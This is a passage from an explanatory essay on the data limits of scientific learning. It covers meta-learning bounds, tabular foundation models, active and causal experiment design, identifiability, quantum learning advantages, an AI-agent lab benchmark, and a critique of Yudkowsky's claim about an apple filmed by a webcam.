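Wang and Honorio (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Meta Sparse Regression*, reached a much more favourable result by assuming that the tasks share a structure. Each task has $p$ possible features, but only the same $k$ features can affect the outcome in any task. Their method pools data from all the earlier tasks and fits a single regression that favours weights of zero, which identifies the shared features after about $k \log p$ observations in total. On a new task, the learner then has to choose only among those $k$ features,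 so the number of observations it needs doesn't grow with $p$.

For example, suppose there are a million possible features, of which only ten matter in any of the tasks and five matter in the new one. Leaving out constant factors, learning the new task from scratch takes about 69 observations. The pooled method takes about 138 earlier observations, which could come from 28 tasks with five each, and then about 8 from the new task. With a billion possible features, learning from scratch would take about 104 observations, and the pooled method would take about 207 earlier observations but still about 8 from the new task.

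Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, studied tasks whose laws are not simple weighted sums of the inputs. The laws combine the same unknown building blocks in different proportions. The blocks can be quite rough, but the later ones matter less and less, so a learner that knows the blocks can learn a new law as fast as if it were very smooth. With ten inputs, blocks of smoothness 1 and proportions that shrink as they would for a law of smoothness 5, the worst-case squared error of any method is at least of order

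$$n^{-1/2} + (nM)^{-1/6},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations in each task, including the new one. More tasks shrink the second term but not the first. With few earlier tasks, halving the error takes 64 times as much data per task. With enough of them, it takes four times as much.

If each task has 100 observations, this lower bound implies that a learner needs at least about 10,000 earlier tasks, or a million measurements in total, to get the faster rate. The guarantee that Kim and colleagues prove for their own method requires about $10^{17}$ tasks, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Nobody knows where the true requirement lies between these two numbers. Learning from so many earlier tasks is worthwhile only if the learner goes on to face many more tasks built from the same blocks, or if the earlier data already exist.

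The theorems are compatible because they assume different environments. Wang and Honorio assume that the hardest part of every task is finding the relevant features, and that these are the same across tasks, so experience removes that difficulty. Kim and colleagues likewise assume that all the tasks share the same building blocks. Lucas and colleagues allow every task to be unrelated to the others, so the learner must learn almost everything anew, and they acknowledge that this may make their bounds too pessimistic. Konobeev and colleagues point out that any worst-case bound over a broad enough class of environments will be similarly pessimistic. In the laboratory example, this worst case corresponds to letting $t^2$ grow without limit, so that $1/t^2$, the value of the prior, falls to zero.

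How far experience can replace new data for a superhuman scientist therefore depends largely on how much the problems of a given science have in common. We can't determine this mathematically, but tests of learned priors on real data offer some evidence.

### Learned priors for small tables

A lot of scientific data comes in small tables, with a row for each patient or material and a column for each measured property. For about 20 years, the best way to predict one column from the others was usually gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees to correct one another's errors and starts from scratch on each table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network that instead starts with a prior learned from other tables.

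Researchers trained TabPFN on about 100 million artificial tables. For each one, a program drew a random network of causes and effects, passed random noise through it and recorded some of the variables as columns. The researchers then hid some entries in one column and trained TabPFN to fill them in. The trained model can make predictions for a new table in one pass, without changing its weights. Its predictions approximate those of a Bayesian learner whose prior is the program that generated the tables.

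Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 features. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 datasets with categorical outcomes, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, the strongest version of boosted trees, averaged 0.752. Tuning both methods to each dataset raised the scores to 0.952 and 0.822. TabPFN also led on average on the 28 datasets with numerical outcomes, although CatBoost won on some individual datasets. These results show that a good prior improves predictions from a fixed amount of data, but not how many fewer rows a learner with that prior would need to predict equally well.

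The artificial tables contain no measurements of the real world, so by the data-processing inequality, training on them can't give TabPFN any information about the world that its designers didn't put into the generating program. The training lets TabPFN make fast predictions based on the designers' broad assumptions about how causes produce data. Without it, those predictions would take an impractical amount of computation. These general assumptions help on so many real tables that tables from different fields seem to have much in common.

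The company Prior Labs released the newest version in September 2026. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that it can handle a million rows and 6,000 features, up from 1,000 rows and 100 features in the first version. It ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. Google's competitor, TabFM, also learns from artificial tables, and Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* reports that it consistently beats heavily tuned conventional methods.

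TabPFN-3.5 also ranks first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark with harder cases, such as predicting for a hospital that is absent from the training data or for a later period. But carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do better on datasets that test on new groups, test on later periods or have very many rows. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them on new groups and later periods. Its weakness on large tables fits the laboratory example, where a prior helps less as data accumulate. Part of its improvement on new groups may come from a change to the generating program, which now produces more tables of this kind. If so, that part came from information added by people who had seen where the old prior failed.

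Results on medical records are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the previous version, TabPFN-3, with a standard form of boosted trees. The trees scored higher on two large databases of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759). TabPFN-3 scored higher on diabetes and heart disease datasets, but by less than the typical variation between runs. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reaches the conclusion in its title. A prior that suits tables in general may add little where conventional methods already have plenty of data.

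### When a new problem breaks the pattern

All of these methods assume that new tasks resemble old ones. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models of this type when the example rows came from one population and the test cases from another. For example, the models saw American voters from outside the South and then predicted who would vote in the South. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. The scores fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the smallest losses for voters and the largest for a test that predicted lead poisoning in children from households at a different level of poverty. (Loza and colleagues also compare training on real and artificial tables, but they class TabPFN as trained on real ones, which contradicts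 its developers, so that comparison is unreliable.)

These changes are mild because the question and the measured variables stay the same. A scientific discovery can depart much further from past experience. Suppose the laboratory tests a compound whose true value is 3 units from the family average, when the typical deviation is about 0.3. After 20 measurements, its expected squared error would be 0.05 if it ignored the family. Using the prior pulls the estimate a third of the way towards the family average and raises the expected squared error to about 1. With the prior, the laboratory needs 134 measurements to bring that error down to 0.05, and about 1,560 instead of 1,000 to reach 0.001.

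A learner with a good general prior can still accept a surprising value quickly if it allows for exceptions. Suppose it assigns a 1 per cent probability to the compound not belonging to the family, in which case the compound's value could easily be 10 units away in either direction. If the first four measurements average 3, the odds are already about 220 to 1 that the compound doesn't belong, and the learner can drop the family prior. For a compound that does belong, the learner loses only about 0.01 bits by taking this precaution.

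Preparing for a surprise is harder when the learner has not considered that kind of surprise. Wang and Honorio's method gives zero weight to every feature outside the shared set, so it can't learn that a new task depends on such a feature, however much data it gets from that task. Kim and colleagues describe a related weakness in networks whose weights stay fixed while they read new examples. These networks can't adapt their building blocks to the new task, and they do worse than the best methods on laws that are smooth in most places but change sharply in a few. A learner that keeps revising its building blocks can avoid this, but it needs more data from the new task. Jeon and Van Roy argue that this kind of mismatch is already common, because language models keep improving as they grow, which indicates that text comes from a process more complex than the models.

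Astronomers' experience with orbits helped them find Neptune but later misled them about Mercury. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit. When Le Verrier later found an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, he again proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers spent decades looking for it. The planet doesn't exist, and Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the drift. A learner with the same experience would have had good reason to expect another planet. To do better than the astronomers, it would have needed to give some probability to a different law of gravity and work out what that law would predict.

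A learner could try to use the history of science to estimate how often old patterns fail. This is meta-learning in which each task is a whole episode of discovery. But there are far fewer such episodes than compounds or tables. When Le Verrier announced the problem with Mercury in 1859, the closest precedent was the successful prediction of Neptune from Newton's laws.

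## How much data can well-chosen experiments save?

When old patterns fail, as they did for Mercury, a learner needs new observations, but it can often choose which ones to make. In active learning, it chooses each observation based on earlier ones, whereas in passive learning it takes observations at random or fixes them all in advance.

In the earlier drug example, every dose at or above some unknown threshold is harmful. Doses run from 0 to 1, and a test always shows correctly whether a dose is harmful. The learner wants to locate the threshold within a range 0.001 wide. After $n$ tests at random doses, the gap between the highest safe dose and the lowest harmful one averages about $2/n$, so this takes about 2,000 tests. Evenly spaced doses take 999. An active learner tests a dose of 0.5 first, then the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. Each test halves the range,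 so ten are enough. Narrowing the range to one millionth takes the active learner 20 tests, compared with 999,999 at evenly spaced doses.

Active learning is still limited to one bit per yes-or-no answer. Each halving test yields that full bit, as in the search for the hidden ship. Random testing takes so long because the learner can already predict the result at most of the doses it tests. Choosing observations saves a lot of data only if ordinary observations carry little information.

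The ten tests have to run one after another, which is slow if each takes weeks. A learner that runs nine tests at once can divide the range by ten in each round, so it reaches 0.001 in three rounds but uses 27 tests instead of ten.

### How noise reduces the advantage

*Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, by Castro and Nowak, covers the case where answers can be wrong. Suppose 10 per cent of answers are wrong at every dose. The learner can keep a probability for each possible threshold, test the dose that has half the probability on either side, and shift probability towards the side the answer favours. Later tests make up for the occasional wrong answer. Their formula for a variant of this method implies that 66 tests bring the average error in the threshold below 0.001. That is more than the ten needed when every answer is right, but the error still falls exponentially with the number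 of tests.

In practice, answers usually become less reliable near the threshold. If the threshold is the dose that harms half of all patients, a slightly higher dose harms only slightly more than half. Halving then leads the learner to the doses where each answer is least informative. Castro and Nowak consider this drop in reliability the most likely case, because small errors in measuring the dose are enough to cause it.

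The table gives their results for the excess error, which is how much more often the learner misclassifies a case than someone who knows the threshold.

| Answers near the threshold | Excess error, chosen tests | Excess error, random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, or wrong at a fixed rate below one half | Falls exponentially | $1/n$ |
| Chance of harm passes steadily through one half | $1/n$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
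| Chance of harm is almost flat around one half | About $n^{-1/2}$ | About $n^{-1/2}$ |

In the middle row, reaching an excess error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 chosen tests or 32,000 random ones, ignoring constants. In the last row, choosing the tests makes almost no difference.

Choosing experiments also helps less when there are many inputs. Suppose ten measured features determine whether a compound is toxic, and the learner knows only that the boundary between toxic and harmless compounds has a limited slope. Even with reliable answers, halving the error takes 512 times as many tests if the learner chooses them and 1,024 times as many if they are random. Tests near one part of the boundary reveal little about distant parts, so the learner still has to cover all of it.

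Finding the best of several options has a similar limit. Suppose a chemist compares ten catalysts. The best works 50 per cent of the time, the second best 49 per cent and the other eight 40 per cent. As with coins, telling two catalysts apart takes a number of trials proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the difference in their success rates. A gap of one percentage point takes 10,000 units of trials, and a gap of ten points takes 100. Testing all ten catalysts equally takes 100,000 units, while dropping the eight poor ones as soon as they fall clearly behind takes 20,800. Nearly all of those 20,800 units go to comparing the top two, and changing the order of trials doesn't make a one-point difference easier to detect. A chemist who would be happy with either can skip that comparison.

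### Finding out what causes what

Choosing experiments can help even more when the question is about causes. If two genes tend to be active together, observation alone often can't show whether one affects the other, or which one does. An experimenter can find out by setting one gene's activity at random, so that nothing else influences it. If the other gene's activity then varies with it, the randomised gene is a cause of that variation.

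Suppose a biologist wants to know which of ten genes directly affect which others, and each gene has three possible levels. Testing every pair separately while holding the other eight genes at each combination of levels could take 295,245 experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, proved that nine are enough. Each experiment randomises one gene and leaves the rest alone, and the correlations among the others supply the missing information. With $N$ variables, $N-1$ such experiments always suffice, and in the worst case all of them are needed, even if the experimenter uses earlier results to choose each one. The worst case arises when every pair of variables is linked and the experimenter happens to randomise effects before their causes.

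An experimenter who can randomise many variables at once needs far fewer experiments. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that about $\log_2 N + 1$ experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. With 1,024 variables, for example, the experimenter can number them in binary, using ten digits each. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and not the other. After a final round of plain observation, the experimenter knows the whole structure from 11 experiments instead of 1,023. If at most 16 variables can be randomised at a time, the number is 191.

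These figures count experiments, not observations. The proofs assume that each experiment yields enough data to reveal every statistical dependence, however weak. In practice, checking whether two genes are still related after accounting for the other eight can require splitting the data into 6,561 groups, one for each combination of the eight genes' levels. The proofs also assume there are no feedback loops or hidden common causes. Eberhardt's *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* gives an example in which, without such assumptions, the causes remain undetermined even after every possible experiment.

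### Two laws with the same orbit

At worst, a badly chosen experiment can't answer the question at all. Yuan and Liu (2026) give a simple example in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* An object moves around a fixed centre under one of two candidate laws. The pull towards the centre either weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or grows in proportion to the distance, as a spring's does. In suitable units, both laws give an acceleration of 1 at a radius of 1.

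If the object starts at radius 1 and moves sideways at speed 1, both laws predict the same circle with the same timing. A learner could watch this orbit forever with a perfect instrument and learn nothing about which law is true. Every mixture of the two laws also predicts this circle, so infinitely many candidates remain.

Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 does separate the laws. The initial acceleration is 0.25 under the gravity-like law and 2 under the spring-like one. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted radii are about 1.980 and 1.842, a difference of 0.138. Suppose a reading of the radius has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best test averages the readings and picks the law whose prediction is closer. It goes wrong if the noise in the average exceeds half the difference, so after $n$ releases the chance of error is

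$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.138\sqrt{n}}{2 \times 0.1}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This is about 25 per cent after one release and 0.9 per cent after 12. With the circular orbit it stays at 50 per cent.

The details of the release also matter a great deal, as Yuan and Liu's calculations show.

| Release radius | Time of reading | Difference in predicted radius | Releases needed for a 1 per cent error |
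|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.083 | 32 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |

The number of releases needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the difference between the two laws' predictions, as in the comparison of catalysts. The physicist, unlike the chemist, can increase this difference. Reading the radius at time 0.6 instead of 0.2 reduces the number of releases from 179 to three. But for releases from a radius of about 1.03, the two laws predict the same position at time 0.6, so no number of readings at that time can distinguish them. Adding a second reading at time 0.3 makes the laws distinguishable, but the difference is so small that the learner needs 22,772 releases.

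A learner can calculate this whole table from the two laws before making any observations. A superhuman theorist could therefore save a great deal of data here, provided it has thought of both laws. A learner that has considered only gravity has no reason to prefer the release to the orbit.

### When experiments can identify a law

The orbit example is about identifiability, which here means that any two different candidate laws predict different average readings in at least one available experiment. Yuan and Liu prove that, with enough experiments, a learner can bring its worst-case error as close to zero as it likes if and only if the laws are identifiable in this sense. They assume that the noise is normally distributed and of known size, that small changes in the law cause small changes in the readings, and that a finite list of candidates can approximate the whole class to any desired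 accuracy.

If two laws predict the same readings in every experiment, no answer has a smaller worst-case error than the one halfway between them. The learner's worst-case squared error is therefore at least a quarter of the squared distance between the laws. For the two orbit laws, the squared difference in acceleration, averaged over radii from 1 to 2, is about 1.24. A learner that sees only the circular orbit therefore can't guarantee an error below 0.31. It can achieve 0.31 with no data by answering with the average of the two laws.

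To prove that identifiability is sufficient, Yuan and Liu describe a learner that lists finitely many representative laws and calculates what each predicts for a set of experiments that separates them. It repeats the experiments, averages the readings and picks the law with the closest predictions. The chance of picking a law that is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. (The list can be too long for any real computer, so this shows only that the data are sufficient.)

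A learner can receive enough bits and still fail, because an instrument may measure one part of a law in great detail and reveal nothing about another part that matters more. Yuan and Liu construct a case in which the readings carry more information than an accurate description of the law requires, yet no learner can reach that accuracy.

An uncalibrated instrument can also make a law unidentifiable. Suppose a learner sends signals to a motor and reads the resulting motion from a sensor, but knows neither the motor's strength nor the sensor's sensitivity. A motor twice as strong with a sensor half as sensitive would give identical readings for every signal. The learner can predict all future readings perfectly and still not know how far anything moves. It can solve this problem by pointing the sensor at an object in a known position.

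### The cost of a law of unknown form

With only two candidates, three good releases were enough. Yuan and Liu also consider a learner that knows almost nothing about the law except that it changes at a limited rate. The law gives the system's velocity in every possible state and for every setting of the controls, which together have $d$ coordinates. The learner can start the system in any state it likes. To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon$, it needs a budget proportional to

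$$\varepsilon^{-(d+2)/2} \text{ if it can read the velocity, and } \varepsilon^{-(d+4)/2} \text{ if it can read only the state.}$$

The first formula is the minimax rate for smooth laws with $b = 1$, solved for the amount of data. The learner has to divide the possible states into about $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$ cells, each about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ wide, and average about $1/\varepsilon$ noisy velocity readings in each cell.

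A learner that can read only the state has to estimate the velocity by letting the system run briefly and dividing the distance moved by the time taken. The run must be short, about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or the system will move to where the velocity is different. Dividing by such a short time magnifies the noise, so each cell needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ readings instead of $1/\varepsilon$. The table shows how much the budget must grow to halve the typical error, which means reducing $\varepsilon$ to a quarter of its value.

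| Coordinates ($d$) | Velocity readings | State readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 32 times |
| 4 | 64 times | 256 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 16,384 times |

Both exponents hold for every strategy, including those that choose each experiment based on all earlier results. Yuan and Liu's proof uses laws under which a learner can't save data with one long run that crosses many cells. In each cell, the system either speeds up and then slows down or does the reverse, and the crossing takes exactly the same time in both cases. A reading therefore depends on at most two cells, the one where the run started and the one the system has reached.

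In the drug example, by contrast, finding that one dose is safe shows that every lower dose is safe too. Adaptive choice saves the most data when one result has implications for many untested cases. If a law can vary independently from place to place, a result in one place gives no information about the others. Few known laws vary this freely, and Yuan and Liu note that greater smoothness or a formula with few unknown constants can change the exponents.

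### Better instruments change the bound

Measuring velocities instead of states divides the amount of data needed by a factor proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, a reduction that no choice of experiments could achieve with state measurements alone. Some quantum instruments reduce the data needed by far more.

Measuring one property of a quantum system can destroy information about others. A conventional experiment measures each copy of the system separately and loses much of this information. A quantum memory can store several copies so that a device can measure them together. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches for systems of $n$ qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. In one task, the learner finishes all its measurements before it is told which property, from a very large set, it has to estimate the size of.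 Conventional experiments need on the order of $2^n$ copies, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 qubits, but with a quantum memory the number doesn't grow with $n$. The conventional limit holds for any amount of ordinary computing power, so a superintelligence with conventional instruments would need more copies for this task than a much less capable learner with a quantum memory.

Huang and colleagues tested a version of this task on a Google quantum processor, using up to 20 qubits for the system and 20 for the memory. The learner had to identify the larger of two properties with at least 70 per cent accuracy. With the memory, it needed far fewer experiments than the proven minimum for any conventional method, even though the processor was noisy. But the processor also prepared the unknown states. Using the method on a natural system would require a sensor that can transfer the system's quantum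 state into the memory intact, which Huang and colleagues acknowledged they did not have.

Liu, Brunel and colleagues (2025) obtained a larger advantage with light in *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform*. They wanted to learn the pattern of random disturbances that a process causes in a series of light pulses. They used pairs of entangled beams, whose fluctuations are linked. They sent one beam through the process, used the other as the memory, and then measured both together. Comparing the beams cancelled much of the quantum noise that would otherwise hide the pattern.

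The university's announcement, *Proven quantum advantage* (Jensen, 2025), describes the result as a cut from 20 million years to 15 minutes. Those figures are for a series of 100 pulses, and the 20 million years is extrapolated from shorter series for one conventional method. Liu and colleagues say that this comparison doesn't amount to a provable advantage. They did prove one for a different task, in which the learner decides which of two families a process of 120 pulses belongs to. With 100,000 samples, which took 12 seconds to collect, their method was right 56 per cent of the time, only a little better than guessing. To do as well, any method without entanglement would need at least $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ samples, more than a billion times as many, which would take over 600 years to collect.

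Kim and Oh (2025), in *On the Fundamental Resource for Exponential Advantage in Quantum Channel Learning*, found that, in a related problem, the size of the memory matters more than the amount of entanglement. Very weak entanglement is enough, but if the memory has too few qubits, the number of samples again grows exponentially.

Quantum instruments have lower bounds of their own. Caro (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for QML*, gives one for estimating $M$ properties of an $n$-qubit system to within $\varepsilon$. Even a learner that can measure all its copies together needs a number of copies of at least the order of

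$$\frac{\min(4^n, \log M)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of copies needed depends only very weakly on $M$, but halving the error still takes four times as many copies, as it does with coin tosses.

### How well do AI agents choose experiments?

Current AI agents seem to be worse at choosing experiments than at interpreting them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five agents on 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and had to commit to a next step. Biologists checked the tasks. Each task had 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided.

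GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5 per cent. The other three agents scored between 18 and 30 per cent. Across all the agents, the pass rate was 47 per cent on criteria about what something was, but 21 per cent on those that required choosing, committing or ranking. The best agent passed 9 per cent of the criteria on experiment design. No agent passed any of the thirteen criteria about which experiment should come first.

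These scores may understate the agents' ability, because a laboratory's actual decision isn't necessarily the best one, and an agent that chose a better experiment could lose marks. Each agent attempted each task only once. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which offers to produce tasks like these for AI developers and so benefits if the agents appear to need the tasks.

The agents often had the relevant knowledge. In one task, a compound that kills cells also triggered an unusually strong early signal from NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes involved in inflammation. Nobody had tested whether the signal helped to kill the cells or merely accompanied their death. Four of the five agents designed the experiment that would settle this but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one extra sentence telling it to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a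 cause from a correlate. Its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. A one-sentence hint also led it to the laboratory's choice on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong.

The hints contained no new biology. The one about the bystander was to run an experiment whose result would differ between two explanations. Releasing the object instead of watching it orbit is useful for the same reason. But whoever wrote the hints already knew what the laboratory had decided, and a scientist facing a new problem has to work out which disagreement matters without such hints.

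## What could a perfect reasoner learn from a falling apple?

Choosing experiments well matters less if ordinary observations already contain most of what a learner wants to know. In the commentary to his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky made the well-known claim that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would need only three frames of a falling apple to come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. One frame might be enough if it also showed how a blade of grass bends. Relativity would perhaps rank below Newtonian mechanics, he wrote, but it would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

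In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 receive a message through flickering stars, at one bit per second. The first 4.2 million bits turn out to be a single frame of video from another universe. After ten years, the physicists have two leading theories of what it shows. The second frame eliminates one of them, and the third provides information about accelerations. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence about how much a real frame reveals, but it illustrates that nobody has ever put ten years of a civilisation's effort into one picture.

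Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit and describes it correctly. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, the same limit as for any yes-or-no experiment. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with across the worlds the learner considers probable. Yudkowsky argues that this limit is far above anything a human civilisation has achieved. For the apple, though, whether the bits are correlated with the quantity being learned matters more than how many there are.

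### Listing a theory, ranking it and confirming it

A learner needs very different amounts of data to consider general relativity as a candidate, to give it a high probability, and to justify accepting it over its rivals.

A perfect reasoner may need no data to list relativity as a hypothesis. Solomonoff induction starts with every computable law on its list, so relativity is included before the first video frame arrives. A real machine has to search for its hypotheses, but mathematics can suggest them. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein used it.

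A perfect reasoner ranks theories by their prior probability and by how well each predicts the frames. Suppose the shortest program that uses relativity to produce the film is 100 bits longer than one in which objects accelerate downwards at a constant rate. Relativity then starts at odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1 against. If both programs predict the three frames equally well, the odds stay the same.

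Confirming relativity requires an observation for which it and Newton's theory give different predictions. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts from the known planets. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) If astronomers know this drift with a standard error of 1 arcsecond, it favours relativity over unmodified Newtonian gravity by $43^2/(2\ln 2)$, or about 1,330 bits, far more than enough to overcome the 100-bit handicap. Le Verrier's unseen planet could also explain the drift, though describing its mass and orbit would take extra bits, so astronomers needed further evidence to rule it out.

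In 2023, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal objected to Yudkowsky's claim, reading it as a claim about how theories would rank. On this reading, the superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and relativity a fairly high one after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, but "direct consideration" suggests more than being one of infinitely many possible hypotheses.

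### What the film measures

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the apple's height in three frames taken $\Delta t$ apart. The natural estimate of its acceleration is

$$a = \frac{x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If each position has an independent error of $\sigma$, the error in $a$ is $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$. The middle position counts twice, so the squared errors add up to $(1 + 4 + 1)\sigma^2 = 6\sigma^2$. With an error of 1 mm and 1/30 of a second between frames, the learner finds that gravity is 9.8 ± 2.2 m/s².

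Three frames can show that the apple is speeding up, but not that its acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration perfectly. Testing that requires at least a fourth frame. The learner also needs to know the scale to calculate the acceleration, since a scene twice as large and twice as far away, with gravity twice as strong, would produce the same film.

Three high-definition frames contain about 150 million bits before compression. If the learner initially considers any acceleration from 0 to 100 m/s² equally likely, the apple's positions in those frames provide about 3.5 bits of information about the strength of gravity. Most of the other bits describe things like the apple's skin and the background.

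More frames help at first. A one-metre fall lasts 0.45 seconds, long enough for 14 frames, and fitting all of them reduces the error to about 0.03 m/s². The table compares this error with the effects the learner would have to detect.

| Effect during a one-metre fall | Size in m/s² |
|---|---|
| Acceleration of the apple | 9.8 |
| Air resistance near the end | Roughly 0.2 |
| Change in gravity between top and bottom | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
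| Relativity's correction to Newton | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Pull of a second apple half a metre away | $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ |

Newton's law implies that gravity is slightly stronger at the bottom of the fall, which is closer to the Earth's centre. If each frame had an independent error of 1 mm, the learner would need to film about 17 billion falls before its error in measuring this change was as small as the change itself. It would also need to know the effect of air resistance extremely precisely, because that effect is tens of thousands of times larger than the change in gravity.

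Even then, it would not know that gravity follows an inverse-square law. Over one metre, inverse-square gravity with its centre 6,400 km away changes by almost exactly as much as inverse-cube gravity with its centre 9,600 km away, with a difference of less than $10^{-13}$ m/s². To tell them apart in practice, the learner needs to know how far away the centre is or observe something much higher up, such as the Moon.

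Relativity makes the apple accelerate faster than Newton's formula predicts by just under one part in a billion, a difference of 0.7 nanometres over the whole fall. A better camera would hardly help, because the learner doesn't know the Earth's mass. Under Newton's law, an Earth heavier by the same fraction would produce almost the same fall, with a difference smaller than an atomic nucleus. This is a failure of identifiability, like the circular orbit that two laws of force predict equally well.

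### titotal's other objections

Newton's theory implies that two falling apples attract each other, but a film would only show them falling side by side. titotal argues that this counts against the theory for a learner that knows nothing about the Earth. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, titotal's estimate of the force, about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, is roughly right, but the acceleration is $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ m/s², not $2 \times 10^{-12}$ as titotal says. Alone in empty space, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not 0.1, and they would collide after about 30 hours, not five days. These corrections don't affect the argument, since a gentle breeze pushes an apple about seven billion times as hard as the other apple pulls it. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but titotal points out that this took a 160 kg ball, a very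 sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents.

To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the learner also has to suppose there is an object outside the picture about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as anything in it. Simpler explanations include the ground pulling equally on everything, or the camera being aboard an accelerating spaceship.

The spaceship helps Yudkowsky's case more than titotal allows. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) begins its account of how Einstein found relativity with the insight that acceleration mimics gravity. General relativity therefore explains naturally why apples of different masses fall together. In Newton's theory, they do so only because the mass that gravity pulls on always equals the mass that resists acceleration, which looks like a coincidence. A learner that noticed this might well put relativity on its list of hypotheses. But a film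 of two apples could confirm that they fall equally fast only to within about half a per cent, while physicists before Einstein had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. A real accelerating spaceship or a uniform pull would also explain why the apples fall together.

titotal's last objection is that both pictures used to illustrate the post came from computer graphics. Neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's, so no learner could have found them there. Like TabPFN's artificial tables, the pictures carry only the information that their makers put into them.

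### Can a real photograph reveal more?

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that the motion is only a small part of the evidence. A photograph also contains shadows, reflections, light bending through water drops and slight colour fringes from the lens. A learner might use these to work out the laws of light, then Einstein's special relativity, and finally general relativity as the natural way to include gravity.

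The last step is plausible for someone who knows what Einstein knew, but the first is hard to take using only webcam footage. For each pixel, the camera records only three totals, one per colour filter, which leaves most of the light's spectrum undetermined. Even with the whole spectrum, titotal argues, the learner would have to interpret it without knowing anything about temperature. The learner also couldn't measure the speed of light. Light crosses a metre in about three billionths of a second, a ten-millionth of the time between frames, so the footage shows only that light is very fast.

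Some defenders also argue that apples could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because they depend on atoms and chemistry. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could simulate every simple universe and keep those that contain apples, cameras and people who take pictures, which is similar to how Yudkowsky describes the theoretical limit. This argument also weakens the objection about computer graphics, because somebody has to exist to make them. But it supports quantum theory, which explains atoms, much more than relativity, because replacing Einstein's gravity with Newton's would make almost no difference to how apples grow. Nobody can run such a simulation, so nobody can check how much probability relativity would gain.

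A program that produces an image has to describe the camera and the scene as well as the laws of physics. This weakens a related reply, that the known laws might fit into less than a kilobyte while an image can hold megabytes, because the camera and the scene may take far more bits than the physics. Solomonoff induction penalizes every bit equally, so it may prefer a world with stranger laws if the camera is easier to describe there. One example is a world consisting of a program that draws apples.

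The defenders may be right that a few million bits are enough to describe the laws, the camera and the scene together. But the film still wouldn't show which law of gravity is true, because data about the apple's skin don't show how gravity changes with distance. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore reasonable if it means that an extremely capable reasoner would think of relativity early, but the film gives little reason to rank relativity highly and could not confirm it.

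Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the history of relativity to argue that theories can come well before the data that support them. When Einstein started work, Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, the drift of Mercury's orbit, and most of the evidence for relativity came after the theory was complete. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a learner can think of a theory with little data. But Einstein also had Maxwell's equations and a century of precise experiments on light, none of which is in the film of the apple.

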